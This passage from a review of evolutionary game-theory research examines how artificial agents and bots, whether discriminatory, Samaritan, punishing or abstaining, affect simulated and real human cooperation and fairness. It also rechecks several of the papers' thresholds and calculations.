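for every x below c/b. With β = 1 (the value in Pires and Santos's later paper) and c = 1, this expression never rises above 6.3% when b = 2, or 13% when b = 1.1. These figures are close to the simulated 5% and 15%, although the calculation leaves out errors, random switching and chance. They also depend heavily on β. With b = 2, fewer than 1% would be enough at β = 0.1, while β = 5 would require about 21%. "A small fraction" is therefore a result about people who respond only moderately to payoffs.

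Pires and Santos reran the model without letting people imitate agents, to check the role of copying. The agents had a weaker effect, but the pattern across norms stayed the same, so part of their effect comes from changing people's payoffs.

The other two designs do badly. Samaritan agents leave cooperation among the simulated people largely unchanged, because defectors exploit them. A few agents that always defect destroy cooperation, even when the benefit of helping is high. In *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, a summary of his doctoral work, Pires (2025) writes that unconditional cooperators undermine cooperation by encouraging people to defect. The 2024 results don't show this, but the later model does for two of the norms.

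The agents' effect also depends on people's attitudes to machines. In one version of the 2024 model, people regard the agents as good whatever they do. Discriminatory agents then raise cooperation sharply under all four norms, including shunning, because discriminators always have someone they can help without losing their good reputation. When people always regard the agents as bad, a few agents still raise cooperation, but larger numbers reduce it, partly because the agents refuse to help each other. Pires and Santos warn against reading the first result as a case for uncritical trust in AI. They also raise an ethical concern about autonomous systems dictating which actions are acceptable.

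With these agents in the population, cooperation under simple standing and stern judging drops only when observers very often assign the wrong reputations or donors very often misremember them. Under image scoring and shunning, such errors have noticeable effects at rates as low as about 1%. A designer using such agents would therefore need to know which norm the community follows. An agent may also apply its own norm, and *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) sets out to identify the norms that language models use.

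### When observers disagree

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone agrees about who is good. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) describes this assumption as a central authority that assigns each reputation, which the whole population then adopts. If people instead judge for themselves, they can disagree because they saw different events or misread the same one, and these disagreements then multiply.

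Suppose Carla once saw Tom answer a question and thinks he is good, while Ana thinks he is bad. Ana refuses to help Tom, which is justified given her opinion of him. Carla thinks Ana has turned away a good member, so she lowers her opinion of Ana. The next week Carla refuses to help Ana, and everybody who still thinks well of Ana lowers their opinion of Carla, even though nobody has tried to exploit anyone.

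Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, define the punishment dilemma as a problem that arises when nothing forces people to agree on reputations. People then disagree, so some defections look unjustified, and others punish the defectors by withholding help.

Stern judging shows how bad this can get. If everyone discriminates, an observer approves of a donor exactly when the two of them agree about the recipient. Let r be the chance that one person considers another good, and suppose that opinions are independent. The donor and observer both consider the recipient good with probability r² and both consider him bad with probability (1 − r)². The chance that the observer considers the donor good is therefore

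r² + (1 − r)².

If r starts at 98%, one round of judgements reduces it to 96%. Later rounds reduce it to 92%, 86%, 76%, 64%, 54% and finally about 50%, even without further mistakes. At that point, half of observers also consider defectors and unconditional cooperators good, because observers approve of helping a good recipient and refusing a bad one, and each recipient is equally likely to be good or bad.

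A discriminatory agent that relied on these opinions would help cooperators and defectors equally often. This would correspond to an error rate of 50% in the one-shot model, at which no number of agents can make cooperating more beneficial than defecting. The agent's conduct would also look arbitrary, since half of the people watching would disagree with any given refusal.

Image scoring avoids the problem because the recipient's reputation doesn't affect the judgment. In Pires and Santos's 2025 model, when people have private opinions and there is no AI, it is the only one of the four norms that supports much cooperation, though still less than 65%. Under the other three, cooperation is close to zero, even when b is considerably larger than c. Image scoring is the simplest of the four norms, and it performs poorly when everyone shares the same opinions.

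### An AI that many people meet

The 2025 model adds a single AI, or equivalently many instances that share one set of opinions. A fraction τ of each person's interactions are with the AI, and the rest are with other people. This frequency of contact seemed the right measure for the busy agent on the forum. People cannot copy the AI, whereas copying produced much of the effect in the 2024 model.

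Pires and Santos also assume that observers apply image scoring to the AI, whatever norm they apply to people. They base this on research which found that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their actions. Observers therefore consider the AI bad whenever it refuses to help someone, even a known defector. If it refuses 40% of the people it meets, then, errors aside, about 40% of people consider it bad at any time.

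A discriminatory AI nevertheless increases cooperation among people under all four norms. Under image scoring and simple standing, even a low τ clearly increases cooperation, which becomes very high under simple standing. Under stern judging and shunning, cooperation changes little until τ is larger, then jumps until almost everyone cooperates. A Samaritan AI lowers cooperation under image scoring and simple standing and mostly has no effect under the other two norms. An AI that always defects generally deters cooperation.

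The AI helps sustain cooperation because it has better information. It deals with far more people than any one person does, and it judges them by how they treat it as well as by what it observes. In the model, the AI counts itself as a good recipient, so it records a person who helps it as good and one who refuses as bad. These judgments don't depend on a third party's reputation, which could be disputed. The AI can therefore direct its help towards cooperators. Human opinions also come to distinguish cooperators from defectors more clearly, which helps human discriminators refuse defectors.

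According to the abstract, limited interactions with the AI are sufficient, but the two harder norms seem to require more than "limited" suggests. Under shunning, if b = 3c, there are no errors and everyone defects, every human recipient has a bad reputation. The first person to cooperate can therefore earn a good reputation only by helping the AI, which she meets in a fraction τ of her interactions. The AI is also the donor in a fraction τ of her turns as recipient, and it helps her only if her reputation is good. Her expected gain is τ²b, which exceeds c only if τ is above 58%. The same calculation for stern judging gives a threshold of 67%.

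Keeping cooperation going is much easier. If everyone already cooperates, anyone who starts to defect immediately gets a bad reputation with the AI, and a τ above c/b, or one third, is enough under either norm. Between a third and roughly 60% of interactions, the outcome therefore depends on how cooperative the population is at the start, although chance can move a finite group between cooperation and defection. An operator who introduces such an AI while people still cooperate would need it in far fewer interactions than one who waits until cooperation has collapsed.

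Once cooperation is established, most of the simulated people help everyone and only some discriminate. Pires and Santos interpret this as people delegating discrimination to the AI. Delegating is convenient, but it makes people's cooperation depend on the AI, because a population of mostly unconditional helpers would be easy to exploit if the AI were switched off.

Cooperation can rise even as people agree less about reputations. As people deal with the AI more often, they disagree less under simple standing and stern judging but more under shunning. Without the AI, people who follow shunning agree fairly well because they think badly of nearly everybody. When some of them gain good reputations, cooperation rises and opinions begin to differ.

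Pires and Santos then let people judge the AI by the same norm they use for each other. Cooperation rises under simple standing and stern judging but falls under shunning. They conclude that the AI does more good when people judge it leniently. Under stern judging, however, people's opinions of one another remain no better than chance, so the AI no longer eases the punishment dilemma. People cooperate under this norm because the AI rewards them for it, much as in the one-shot model.

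The assumption that all instances of the AI agree removes one source of disagreement, but it also means that they all make the same mistakes. If the AI wrongly records a cooperator as a defector, every instance refuses to help her at once, whereas if one person makes that mistake, she loses only that person's help. Sharing opinions across instances would need something like a common database of people's conduct, which could run into legal limits on scoring people. Pires and Santos say that they do not mean to support algorithmic discrimination, and that reputations in their model reflect only whether someone cooperates. They ran no experiments with people for this paper.

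### Missing information

An agent may also know nothing about the person it interacts with. Kim and Murase distinguish two ways this can happen and find that their effects differ greatly, as long as everybody shares the same opinions.

In the first case, observers miss some actions, and a donor whom nobody saw keeps her old reputation. This does not affect whether cooperation is stable. If observers see one action in four, each action is a quarter as likely to be judged, but each judgment lasts four times as long, and the two effects cancel. The result assumes that people stay long enough for their reputations to be updated, so it does not cover someone who visits a forum only twice.

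In the second case, the recipient's reputation is sometimes unavailable, and both the donor and the observers treat him as unknown. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, had studied this problem earlier. If a reputation is available with probability q, cooperation can be stable only when

qb > c.

With b = 5c, people must be able to look up at least one reputation in five. Kim and Murase also show that full cooperation requires donors to help recipients whose reputations they cannot look up, and to earn a good reputation for doing so. They compare this to "innocent until proven guilty".

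For a discriminatory agent, this suggests helping newcomers. Reputations in the model go missing at random, but on a real forum Tom could open a new account whenever his old one got a bad reputation, and an agent that helped every newcomer would keep helping him. An agent that refused every newcomer would avoid this, but it would also turn away people who had done nothing wrong and had no history to prove it.

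Kim and Murase also report how ordinary errors affect cooperation when opinions are shared. If observers assign the wrong reputation 10% of the time, donors fail to give 10% of the help they intended, and observers mistake 10% of defections for cooperation, two of the best-known norms need the benefit of helping to be about 1.5 times the cost to sustain cooperation. Shared mistakes therefore do fairly little damage. Disagreement does far more. When opinions are not shared, missed observations also do harm, because people who see different events form different opinions. Kim and Murase cite earlier work showing that if hardly anyone sees each action, so that opinions become fully independent, no norm can sustain stable cooperation in a population where everyone uses the same strategy.

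Wei and colleagues studied groups of three or more people who contribute to a common pool, with shared reputations. The norms that best sustained cooperation all required players to help if all the others were good, but to withhold help if one of them was bad. An agent that followed this rule on a shared project would refuse the good members along with the bad one. Under 12 of the 128 most successful combinations of norm and strategy for three players, the population could also drift towards a state in which almost everyone was bad. This happened once too few people were good, when bad members found it hard to regain a good reputation.

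### Children and a robot

These results all concern simulated people. Neto, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*, tested whether real people respond to a machine's reputation. They recruited 131 children aged 8 to 10 at a school in a Western European country. Each child watched a small robot play a game with another child, then played the same game with the robot.

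Both players began with three LEGO bricks and chose whether to play them. If both did, each ended with five. If only one did, that player lost all three. A player who didn't play their bricks kept three, whatever the other did. Researchers had told the first child to cooperate, and the robot either cooperated or refused. The children's bricks went towards a tower they were building together.

Of the 58 children who had seen the robot cooperate, 81% cooperated with it, compared with 36% of the 58 who had seen it refuse. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), so the children used what they had seen. Neto and colleagues excluded the other 15 children because they had not followed the instruction to cooperate in the demonstration game.

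It is less clear whether they were reciprocating. The game is a Stag Hunt, in which cooperating is the better choice if the partner cooperates too, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma defecting is always the better choice. A child who wanted as many bricks as possible should cooperate whenever she thought the robot was at least 60% likely to cooperate, because 60% of five bricks is three. Seeing the robot refuse would lower her estimate, and she might then keep her bricks out of caution rather than to withhold help from a defector. Neto and colleagues acknowledge that trust plays a role in this game and propose using other games to separate the two motives.

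The experiment also cannot show which norm the children used. The robot's partner always cooperated, so every refusal by the robot was a refusal to help a cooperator, which all four norms condemn. Showing some children a robot that turned away a known defector would test whether they regard such a refusal as justified. The 2025 model assumes that people will not see it as justified when a machine does it. The robot was not discriminatory either, since a researcher outside the room controlled it and had it cooperate with every child in the second game. The study therefore supports the claim that a machine's observed behaviour affects how people treat it, but does not test whether a selective machine makes people more cooperative with each other. Pires reports that he is developing experiments on how people assign reputations in mixed groups.

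Neto and colleagues also used the two percentages to simulate a robot that learns. In each of 2,000 rounds, the robot meets a new child who has seen its previous action. The child cooperates with probability 0.81 if the robot cooperated and 0.36 if it refused. A robot that always cooperates averages about four bricks a round, compared with three for one that always refuses. Two standard learning algorithms, tuned for this game, cooperated about 95% and 93% of the time, while a third, Thompson sampling, cooperated only 60% of the time.

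Learning was difficult for the algorithms because the reward for cooperating depends on what the robot did in the round before. A robot that cooperates just after refusing faces a child who saw the refusal. If children never cooperated after seeing a refusal, that first attempt would always earn nothing, and the robot could learn not to cooperate. Cooperation can collapse when people are this strict and the robot uses UCB1, one of the two more successful algorithms. The third of children who trusted the robot despite its record gave such an algorithm a chance to learn that cooperating could be rewarded.

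## Fair and selective AI in the Ultimatum Game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a discriminatory agent withholds help from people who don't help others. In the Ultimatum Game, it instead offers more to people who would refuse a small share and less to people who would accept one.

In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers a receiver part of a sum of money. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. Suppose Ben has £10 and offers Ana £1. If Ana cares only about money, she should accept, since £1 is better than nothing, and if Ben expects her to accept, he has no reason to offer more. But people often refuse such offers, and most proposers offer much more than the minimum.

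Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, used the game to compare three designs of AI agent. Most earlier models let everyone play both roles. Here each player keeps one role, much as employers and job applicants do. There are 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers, and the sum to divide is 1. A proposer offers either 0.5, the fair offer, or 0.1, the low offer. A receiver is either demanding, refusing anything below 0.5, or undemanding, accepting both. The agents are of three kinds:

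- Samaritan proposers offer 0.5 to everyone.
- Samaritan receivers, or strict receivers, refuse every low offer.
- Discriminatory proposers offer 0.5 to receivers they predict would refuse less, and 0.1 to the rest.

People copy others in their own role by the Fermi rule, and the role model can be an AI agent.

### What each player earns

A fair proposer always earns 0.5, because everyone accepts. A proposer who makes low offers keeps 0.9 when the receiver is undemanding and gets nothing otherwise, so he averages

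0.9 × (undemanding share of all receivers).

Low offers therefore pay better until more than four ninths of receivers refuse them. Strict receivers add to that share directly.

Demanding and undemanding receivers both get 0.5 from a fair offer, but only undemanding receivers get anything from a low one. A demanding receiver therefore never earns more than an undemanding one, however many Samaritan proposers there are, and earns the same only when every human proposer is also fair.

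Discriminatory proposers pay a demanding receiver 0.5 and an undemanding one 0.1. If there are M of them and L of the 100 human proposers make low offers, a demanding receiver's advantage per game is

(0.4M − 0.1L) / (100 + M).

Being demanding is advantageous when 4M is greater than L. Once all the human proposers are fair, a single discriminatory agent is enough to make being demanding advantageous.

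### From low offers to fair ones

New behaviour is again so rare that each population is nearly always uniform, which leaves four possible states. In each, people earn the following from each other:

| Human proposers | Human receivers | Proposer earns | Receiver earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Demanding | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fair | Undemanding | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Low | Demanding | 0 | 0 |
| Low | Undemanding | 0.9 | 0.1 |

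Without agents, the population tends to end up in the last row. It can reach full fairness (the first row) in two ways. If proposers change first, the first fair proposer gives up 0.4 per game. Receivers then have no reason to prefer either threshold, so they drift. If receivers change first, the first demanding receiver gives up only 0.1, and proposers then gain 0.5 by becoming fair.

Samaritan proposers help with the first of these steps by setting an example for other proposers. At β = 1, about 14 of them are enough to make a shift to fair offers possible. But receivers keep drifting, and when receivers are undemanding, proposers can fall back to low offers. At β = 100, Samaritan proposers have no effect.

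Strict AI receivers make low offers less profitable for proposers. They also never change strategy, so the human receivers' drift between strategies usually ends with everyone demanding. When all offers are fair and one strict receiver is present, a single demanding person's strategy has a 19% chance of spreading to all the human receivers, compared with 1% without the agent.

The table gives the share of time spent in full fairness at β = 0.1, calculated from the paper's equations.

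| Agents added | Time in full fairness |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One discriminatory proposer | 37% |
| One Samaritan proposer | 46% |
| One strict receiver | 98% |

At β = 1, one strict receiver achieves only about 22%, but two achieve more than 99%. When selection is weak, then, discriminatory agents are the least useful of the three, which resembles the reversal in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This is partly because people can copy these agents. Song and colleagues assume that human proposers see a discriminatory agent as a fair proposer only as often as it meets a demanding receiver. Where every receiver is undemanding, the agent makes low offers, which people can then copy.

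### Fifty-eight agents or eight

The order changes under strong selection. Song and colleagues report that at β = 100, full fairness requires about 58 strict receivers but only about 8 discriminatory proposers.

Neither number of agents is large enough to make fairness more profitable in a population where everyone is unfair. With 58 strict receivers and 100 undemanding people, a low offer earns 0.57 on average and a fair one 0.5. The two earn the same with 80 strict receivers, so fair offers earn more only with at least 81. With 8 discriminatory proposers and 100 people making low offers, a demanding receiver averages 0.04 and an undemanding one 0.1. The two earn the same with 25 discriminatory proposers, so demanding receivers earn more only with at least 26.

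The long-run threshold can be lower than this, because a population could spend most of its time in full fairness even if leaving unfairness took an unlikely run of luck, provided that leaving fairness took an even unlikelier one. But the probabilities at β = 100 are so small that ordinary computer arithmetic cannot be trusted with them, and redoing the calculation with logarithms gives different thresholds:

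| Design | Reported | Recalculated | Needed for the first step to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict receivers | about 58 | 76 | 81 |
| Discriminatory proposers | about 8 | 13 | 26 |

With 58 strict receivers or 8 discriminatory proposers, the recalculated population spends practically all its time in unfairness.

The likely cause is overflow. The formula for a fixation probability sums terms that can be too large for standard double-precision arithmetic, which cannot hold a number above about 10^308. The sum drops below this limit at exactly 58 strict receivers for the first fair proposer in an unfair population, and at 7 discriminatory proposers for the first demanding receiver. These numbers closely match Song and colleagues' thresholds, but confirming that overflow produced them would require their code.

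The recalculated long-run figures are not much use to a designer either, because in practice the population would stay wherever it started. With 76 strict receivers, the first fair proposer has about a 10^−49 chance of taking over, and with 13 discriminatory proposers, the first demanding receiver's chance is around 10^−183. Changing an unfair population at this β would take 81 strict receivers or 26 discriminatory proposers. With 26 discriminatory proposers, a lone demanding receiver has a 27% chance of taking over. The change therefore takes about a third as many discriminatory proposers as strict receivers, whereas the reported figures suggest a seventh.

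Their lead also depends on how low the low offer is. Keeping the fair offer at 0.5 and asking again how many agents would make the first step pay:

| Low offer | Strict receivers | Discriminatory proposers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81 | 26 |
| 0.2 | 61 | 67 |
| 0.3 | 41 | 151 |

Raising the low offer reduces what proposers gain by making it, which helps strict receivers. But it also means receivers give up more by refusing, and it narrows the gap between what discriminatory agents offer the two kinds of receiver. On the recalculated long-run measure, discriminatory agents still lead when the low offer is 0.2 but have lost their lead by 0.3. Song and colleagues likewise find that the discriminatory design does best when the low offer is very low and the fair offer is high, though they don't compare the thresholds in this way.

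They also find that Samaritan agents do worse on average as the low offer rises, and attribute this to low offers becoming more rewarding for proposers. That can't be right, since a proposer who offers more keeps less. A better explanation is that, under weaker selection, populations usually stop being unfair when receivers become demanding first, and when the low offer is higher, those receivers give up more by rejecting it.

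### Why 88% and 50% are not comparable

Song and colleagues then varied the number of agents, the two offers and β together. The population spent nearly all its time in full fairness in roughly 88% of settings with Samaritan agents, compared with about 50% with discriminatory agents. Samaritan agents appear clearly better here, which seems inconsistent with the paper's claim that the discriminatory design outperforms both Samaritan types.

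However, the two grids differ in how many agents they include. The Samaritan grid combines 0 to 100 Samaritan proposers with 0 to 100 strict receivers, so it averages 100 agents and has at most 200. The discriminatory grid has 0 to 100 discriminatory proposers and no strict receivers, so it averages 50. One in 21 settings in the discriminatory grid has no agents, compared with one in 441 in the Samaritan grid.

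A fairer test would compare discriminatory proposers with Samaritan proposers working alone. The paper nearly gives the figure for Samaritan proposers alone. When the Samaritan grid contains no strict receivers, the average share of time in full fairness is about 0.3, and it rises to 1 as strict receivers increase to 100. Discriminatory proposers therefore seem to do better than Samaritan ones, and most of the 88% comes from the strict receivers. Both percentages need some caution because a quarter of each grid is at β = 100, where the arithmetic is in doubt.

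Song and colleagues report that at β = 100 the two Samaritan types can replace each other one for one, so that 20 strict receivers and 38 Samaritan proposers do as well as 58 strict receivers. This finding is also doubtful, because when the calculation is redone with logarithms, that mixture leaves the population unfair too.

### People who would accept little are given little

Suppose Ana would accept £1 out of £10 and Carla would reject anything below £5. A discriminatory proposer offers Ana £1 and Carla £5. Ana has taken nothing from anyone, unlike the person the agent turned away on the programmers' forum, who had taken other members' time and given nothing back.

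Song and colleagues regard this as enforcing fairness. They describe the smaller offers as a sanction on undemanding receivers that rewards fair behaviour, and they recommend "strategic enforcement" over setting a good example. Their view has some merit, because low offers are profitable only if enough people accept them, so Ana's willingness to take £1 makes things worse for other receivers. If the agents lead her and others to hold out for more, they will refuse low offers from human proposers, who will then have to raise them.

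But the sanction falls on the person who was already getting the worse deal. Ben, who makes the low offers, never meets an AI proposer and loses nothing until receivers change. Strict receivers penalize Ben directly, since he gets nothing whenever he makes one of them a low offer, but their refusals also destroy money. With 58 strict receivers in an otherwise unfair population, 37% of human proposers' games leave both sides with nothing.

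A discriminatory proposer also behaves exactly as a selfish one would if it knew the lowest offer each person would accept. It keeps 0.9 from Ana and 0.5 from Carla, the most it could get from each. A company could deploy such an agent purely for profit, and outsiders would have trouble telling it from one meant to promote fairness. Whether these agents lead to fairness depends on how many there are. If 20 of them join 100 human proposers who make low offers, a demanding receiver averages 0.083 and an undemanding one 0.1. Receivers then have no reason to become more demanding, and the agents continue to keep 90% of the money.

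Refusing a low offer is also easier in the model than it often is in real life. A simulated receiver becomes demanding by copying someone who earns more. A job applicant with rent due next week may know that others get better offers by refusing, but be unable to risk it. The simulated people respond only to what they and their role models earn. They have no aversion to getting less than others, although Song and colleagues say that strict receivers exploit this aversion.

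Perfect prediction is another assumption, which Song and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an agent misjudges a fraction ε of receivers of each kind. A demanding receiver whom it takes for an undemanding one gets a low offer and refuses it, so both end up with nothing. An undemanding receiver whom it misjudges gets 0.5. If all human proposers make low offers, being demanding pays only when the agents' share of all proposers exceeds

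0.1 / (0.5 − 0.9ε).

At an error rate of 10%, the number of agents needed rises from 26 to 33, and at 20% it rises to 46.

### When people can choose any offer

With only two possible offers, a proposer who abandons the low one must offer an equal split. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) simulates people who can choose any offer and any minimum acceptable offer up to a half. Everyone plays both roles, and a tenth of people's interactions are with AI agents. As proposers, the agents infer the least that each person would accept and offer that amount. As receivers, they are more likely to accept higher offers, and they accept an offer of 0.25 half the time.

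Three outcomes are possible, depending largely on the offers and minimums people start with. In one, both rise to a level set by the agents. In another, both fall to zero, as they would without agents. In the third, which Cimpeanu and Stewart call "unintended consequences", people make offers that satisfy the agents but demand so much that they refuse each other's offers.

Suppose the agents in their equations accept 8% of offers at 0.21 and 92% at 0.29. In the successful outcome, people offer and demand about 0.26, around half of an equal split. In the unintended third outcome, they offer about 0.31 but demand 0.5. Every offer from one person to another therefore fails, so nine tenths of people's interactions produce nothing, while the agents' offers of 0.5 all succeed.

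In this analysis, people get stuck at low offers because they change their offers gradually. Raising an offer from 0.31 to 0.32 doesn't help if everyone wants 0.5, and it costs the proposer slightly more with each agent. Song and colleagues allow only two offers, so their proposers escape the same deadlock at once by switching to the higher offer, which everybody accepts. This simplification may be a large part of why they find that such deadlocks rarely last.

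Cimpeanu and Stewart report that the deadlock disappears if the agents are stricter as receivers, accepting an offer of 0.5 half the time. In their model, then, agents that reward demanding people are safer if they also insist on fair offers. The successful outcome also requires the agents' probability of accepting to rise steeply enough with the offer. Otherwise, people gain too little from the agents to justify offering more to everyone.

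### Offers to groups

In *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents*, Santos, Pacheco and colleagues (2019) had already combined the two Samaritan roles in one agent. They studied a version of the game in which one player makes an offer to a whole group. If enough members accept, the offer stands and the group shares it equally. The fixed agents always offer 0.6 and refuse anything lower, whoever they deal with. In groups of ten where five responders must accept, and with β = 1, replacing 10% of a population of 100 with these agents eventually leads more than 80% of the population to behave like them.

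Santos and colleagues give two reasons: there are more fair players to copy, and low offers fail more often. Because each agent plays both roles, their result cannot show which reason matters more. Song and colleagues separate the roles, so they can attribute most of the Samaritans' success to refusal. Santos and colleagues had suggested that later work study offers that discriminate between responders.

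The study also included an online experiment in which 400 participants each stated an offer and the least they would accept. In groups of ten, they offered 27% on average when one acceptance was enough and 35% when all nine responders had to accept. In groups of five, the averages were 28% and 33%. Requiring more acceptances thus made people more generous, as the model predicts. None of the participants played with an AI agent, so the experiment does not test how fixed agents would affect people's behaviour.

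It does give some idea of how generous selective offers would be at first. The lowest offer participants would accept averaged between 18% and 23%, depending on the rule and the group size, and was below the average offer under every rule. People may set different minimums when they face a proposer alone. But if their minimums were similar, an agent that offered each person only her minimum would start out less generous than the human proposers it was supposed to improve.

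## Bots that punish defectors or decline to play

The strict receivers in the Ultimatum Game gave up money to make an unfair proposer lose more. This is costly punishment, which means giving up something of your own to impose a loss on somebody else. An agent that withholds help from Tom on the programmers' forum gives up nothing. If it spends an hour gathering evidence to have his account suspended, that is costly punishment, because it gives up time and Tom ends up worse off than if it had ignored him.

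### Why cooperators leave punishing to others

Take the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, and let punishers pay 0.4 to take 1.2 from anyone who defects against them. Your payoff is then:

| Your strategy | Against a cooperator who never punishes | Against a punisher | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, never punish | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| Cooperate and punish defectors | 4 | 4 | −1.4 |
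| Defect | 5 | 3.8 | 0 |

Defecting against a punisher earns 3.8 points and cooperating earns 4, so the fine is just large enough to deter defection. But a cooperator who never punishes does at least as well as a punisher in every column. If one person in ten defects, she is ahead by 0.04 points per game. People copy her, punishers become rarer, and defecting again earns more than cooperating. This is called the second-order free-rider problem, because she benefits from enforcement while others give up points to provide it.

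Making people punish those who fail to punish defectors doesn't solve the problem. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) point out in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* that someone must then punish those who neglect this second duty, and so on without end. They also note that punishers risk retaliation.

A programmed agent can stop this regress because it punishes without needing an incentive. It never compares its earnings with anyone else's, so it keeps punishing at a loss that would make a person stop. Its operator still has to cover that loss of 1.4 points for every defector the agent meets.

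Punishing also requires less information than withholding help, because a punishing agent can respond to what a stranger has just done. A discriminatory agent must know before it acts whether the stranger cooperates, which is the hardest assumption to satisfy in Booker and colleagues' model.

The drawback is that a small fine gives a weak incentive. If a share p of a large population punishes and the fine is f, cooperators earn more than defectors when

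pf > c.

This is the earlier condition αb > c with the fine in place of the benefit. Here, punishers must make up 83% of the population, compared with 20% for discriminatory agents that recognise everyone correctly.

*Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) reports that in experiments where people contribute to a common pool, contributions fall over time without punishment and rise when players can punish each other. In some societies, however, people also punish cooperators. This is more common where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law are weak, and it can stop punishment from deterring defectors.

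### How punishing spreads by imitation

Shen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Simple bots breed social punishment in humans*, added bots that always cooperate and punish defectors. The journal version is called *Prosocial punishment bots breed social punishment in human players*, but these "human players" are simulated imitators too. The imitators don't know which players are bots, and they start evenly divided among four strategies: the three in the table and "antisocial punishment", which means defecting and paying to fine cooperators.

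The table uses Shen and colleagues' fines and costs, converted to the b = 5 game. Their main selection intensity corresponds to β = 2.5 on this scale.

Suppose there is one bot for each person. Defectors initially earn 0.4 points per game more than cooperators who never punish, because five eighths of the population punishes, which is too few to deter defection. But over half of the players a person might copy are bots or human punishers. A defector who compares herself with a bot copies it 22% of the time, even though it earns less. As more people punish, defecting loses its advantage.

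Once defectors are gone, punishers and other cooperators earn the same, so people gain nothing by choosing one strategy over the other. The bots then lead people toward punishing, because they always punish and so remain an example to copy. Strict receivers had the same effect in the Ultimatum Game on receivers whose strategies were drifting.

When run step by step, Shen and colleagues' equations for this game predict that nearly everyone becomes a punisher if there is one bot per person. With one bot for every two people, only about 8% punish and the rest defect. One Samaritan bot per person would do little better, keeping about 9% of people cooperating.

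Shen and colleagues report that the bots help only when imitation is fairly weak. When imitation is strong, hardly anyone copies a bot that earns less, and defectors take over. Their equations also imply that if everyone in a large, well-mixed population already punished defectors, they would continue to do so even under strong imitation, provided that the fine exceeded c.

### Where the bots are placed

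On a square lattice, bots help punishers modestly. Placing bots in half of the positions lowers the minimum b at which punishers can take over from about 7 times c to about 6 times c.

Bots do better if people sometimes copy the majority of their neighbours instead of a successful neighbour. When b = 6c and people do this 5% of the time, punishing takes over with 30% bots. If they do it 30% of the time, 15% bots is enough. Conformity helps because a group of people who have started punishing around a bot can win over their neighbours, even when punishing doesn't earn more.

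Placement matters far more on a scale-free network, because of its hubs. The table shows the share of bots needed for punishing to take over completely:

| Placement of bots | b = 3c | b = 2c |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected positions | 2% | 10% |
| Random positions | 25% | 50% |
| Least-connected positions | does not take over | does not take over |

Deterrence can't explain these results. When b = 3c, the fine is only 0.6c, so defecting would still earn more per game than cooperating even if everyone punished.

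More likely, hubs look successful because they play so many games. With c = 1 and the four strategies equally common, a bot with 50 neighbours earns about 12 points in total, while a defector with four neighbours, including the bot, earns about 6. But the defector earns far more per game, 1.6 points to the bot's 0.25. If people compared averages instead of totals, hubs could lose most of their advantage. Someone choosing where to deploy such agents would need to know whether real people compare totals or averages.

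Bots that defect, whether or not they also punish cooperators, always reduce or destroy cooperation in these simulations. Adding equal numbers of every kind of bot also cancels the benefit of the cooperative ones. Shen and colleagues relate this to fake accounts controlled by powerful organisations, and warn that malicious operators could use them to undermine cooperation more easily than others could use them to build it.

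The model leaves out cooperators who punish other cooperators and defectors who punish other defectors, a strategy that earlier work suggested might help punishment evolve. García and Traulsen's warning about leaving out strategies applies here too. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings need testing in experiments, and that people's attitudes to bots would affect the result if they knew which players were bots.

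### Bots that decline to play

In an optional Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can also abstain, which gives both players a small, certain payoff. *Small Bots, Big Impact* (Sharma, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studies bots that always cooperate and bots that always abstain. The abstaining bots refuse to play with anyone, unlike an agent that refuses only defectors or users of certain AI systems.

Without bots, everyone in a well-mixed population ends up abstaining. Defectors first displace cooperators, but then earn nothing from each other, so abstainers do better. A lone cooperator among abstainers has nobody to cooperate with.

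Anybody who plays with an always-cooperating bot earns more than someone who abstains, but defectors benefit most. Sharma and colleagues find that cooperation takes over when imitation is weak and defection takes over when it is strong.

In their equations, with b = 6c and the payoff for mutual cooperation scaled to 1, keeping everyone cooperating takes 22 bots per 100 people at β = 1 and about 640 per 100 at β = 10.

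Always-abstaining bots make no difference in a well-mixed population. They give cooperators and defectors the same payoff, so neither gains on the other.

On a lattice, the ranking of the two designs reverses under strong imitation (β = 10), where always-cooperating bots can reduce cooperation and abstaining bots increase it. Without bots, defectors displace cooperators, abstainers displace defectors, and cooperators displace abstainers. Abstaining bots interrupt this cycle by making it harder for defectors to reach cooperators.

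When b = 3c and bots occupy 40% of the lattice, defectors die out and cooperators take over most of the space left by abstainers. At 50%, cooperation is lower because the bots surround groups of cooperators and stop them spreading. When imitation is weak, abstaining bots fail to sustain cooperation even on the lattice, and most people abstain.

Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, compare bots that give nothing to anyone with bots that mirror each person's behaviour, as discriminatory agents do. People can't copy either kind in the main model. If everyone has k neighbours, mirroring bots lead people to cooperate more than half the time when their share of the network exceeds

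((c/b)k − 1) / (k − 1).

For neutral bots, the threshold is this figure divided by c/b. With four neighbours and b = 3c, the thresholds are 11% for mirroring bots and 33% for neutral ones. As k increases, the threshold for mirroring bots approaches c/b, which is the threshold for discriminatory agents in a well-mixed population. Local connections therefore reduce the number of selective agents needed, at least under the very weak selection these formulas assume.

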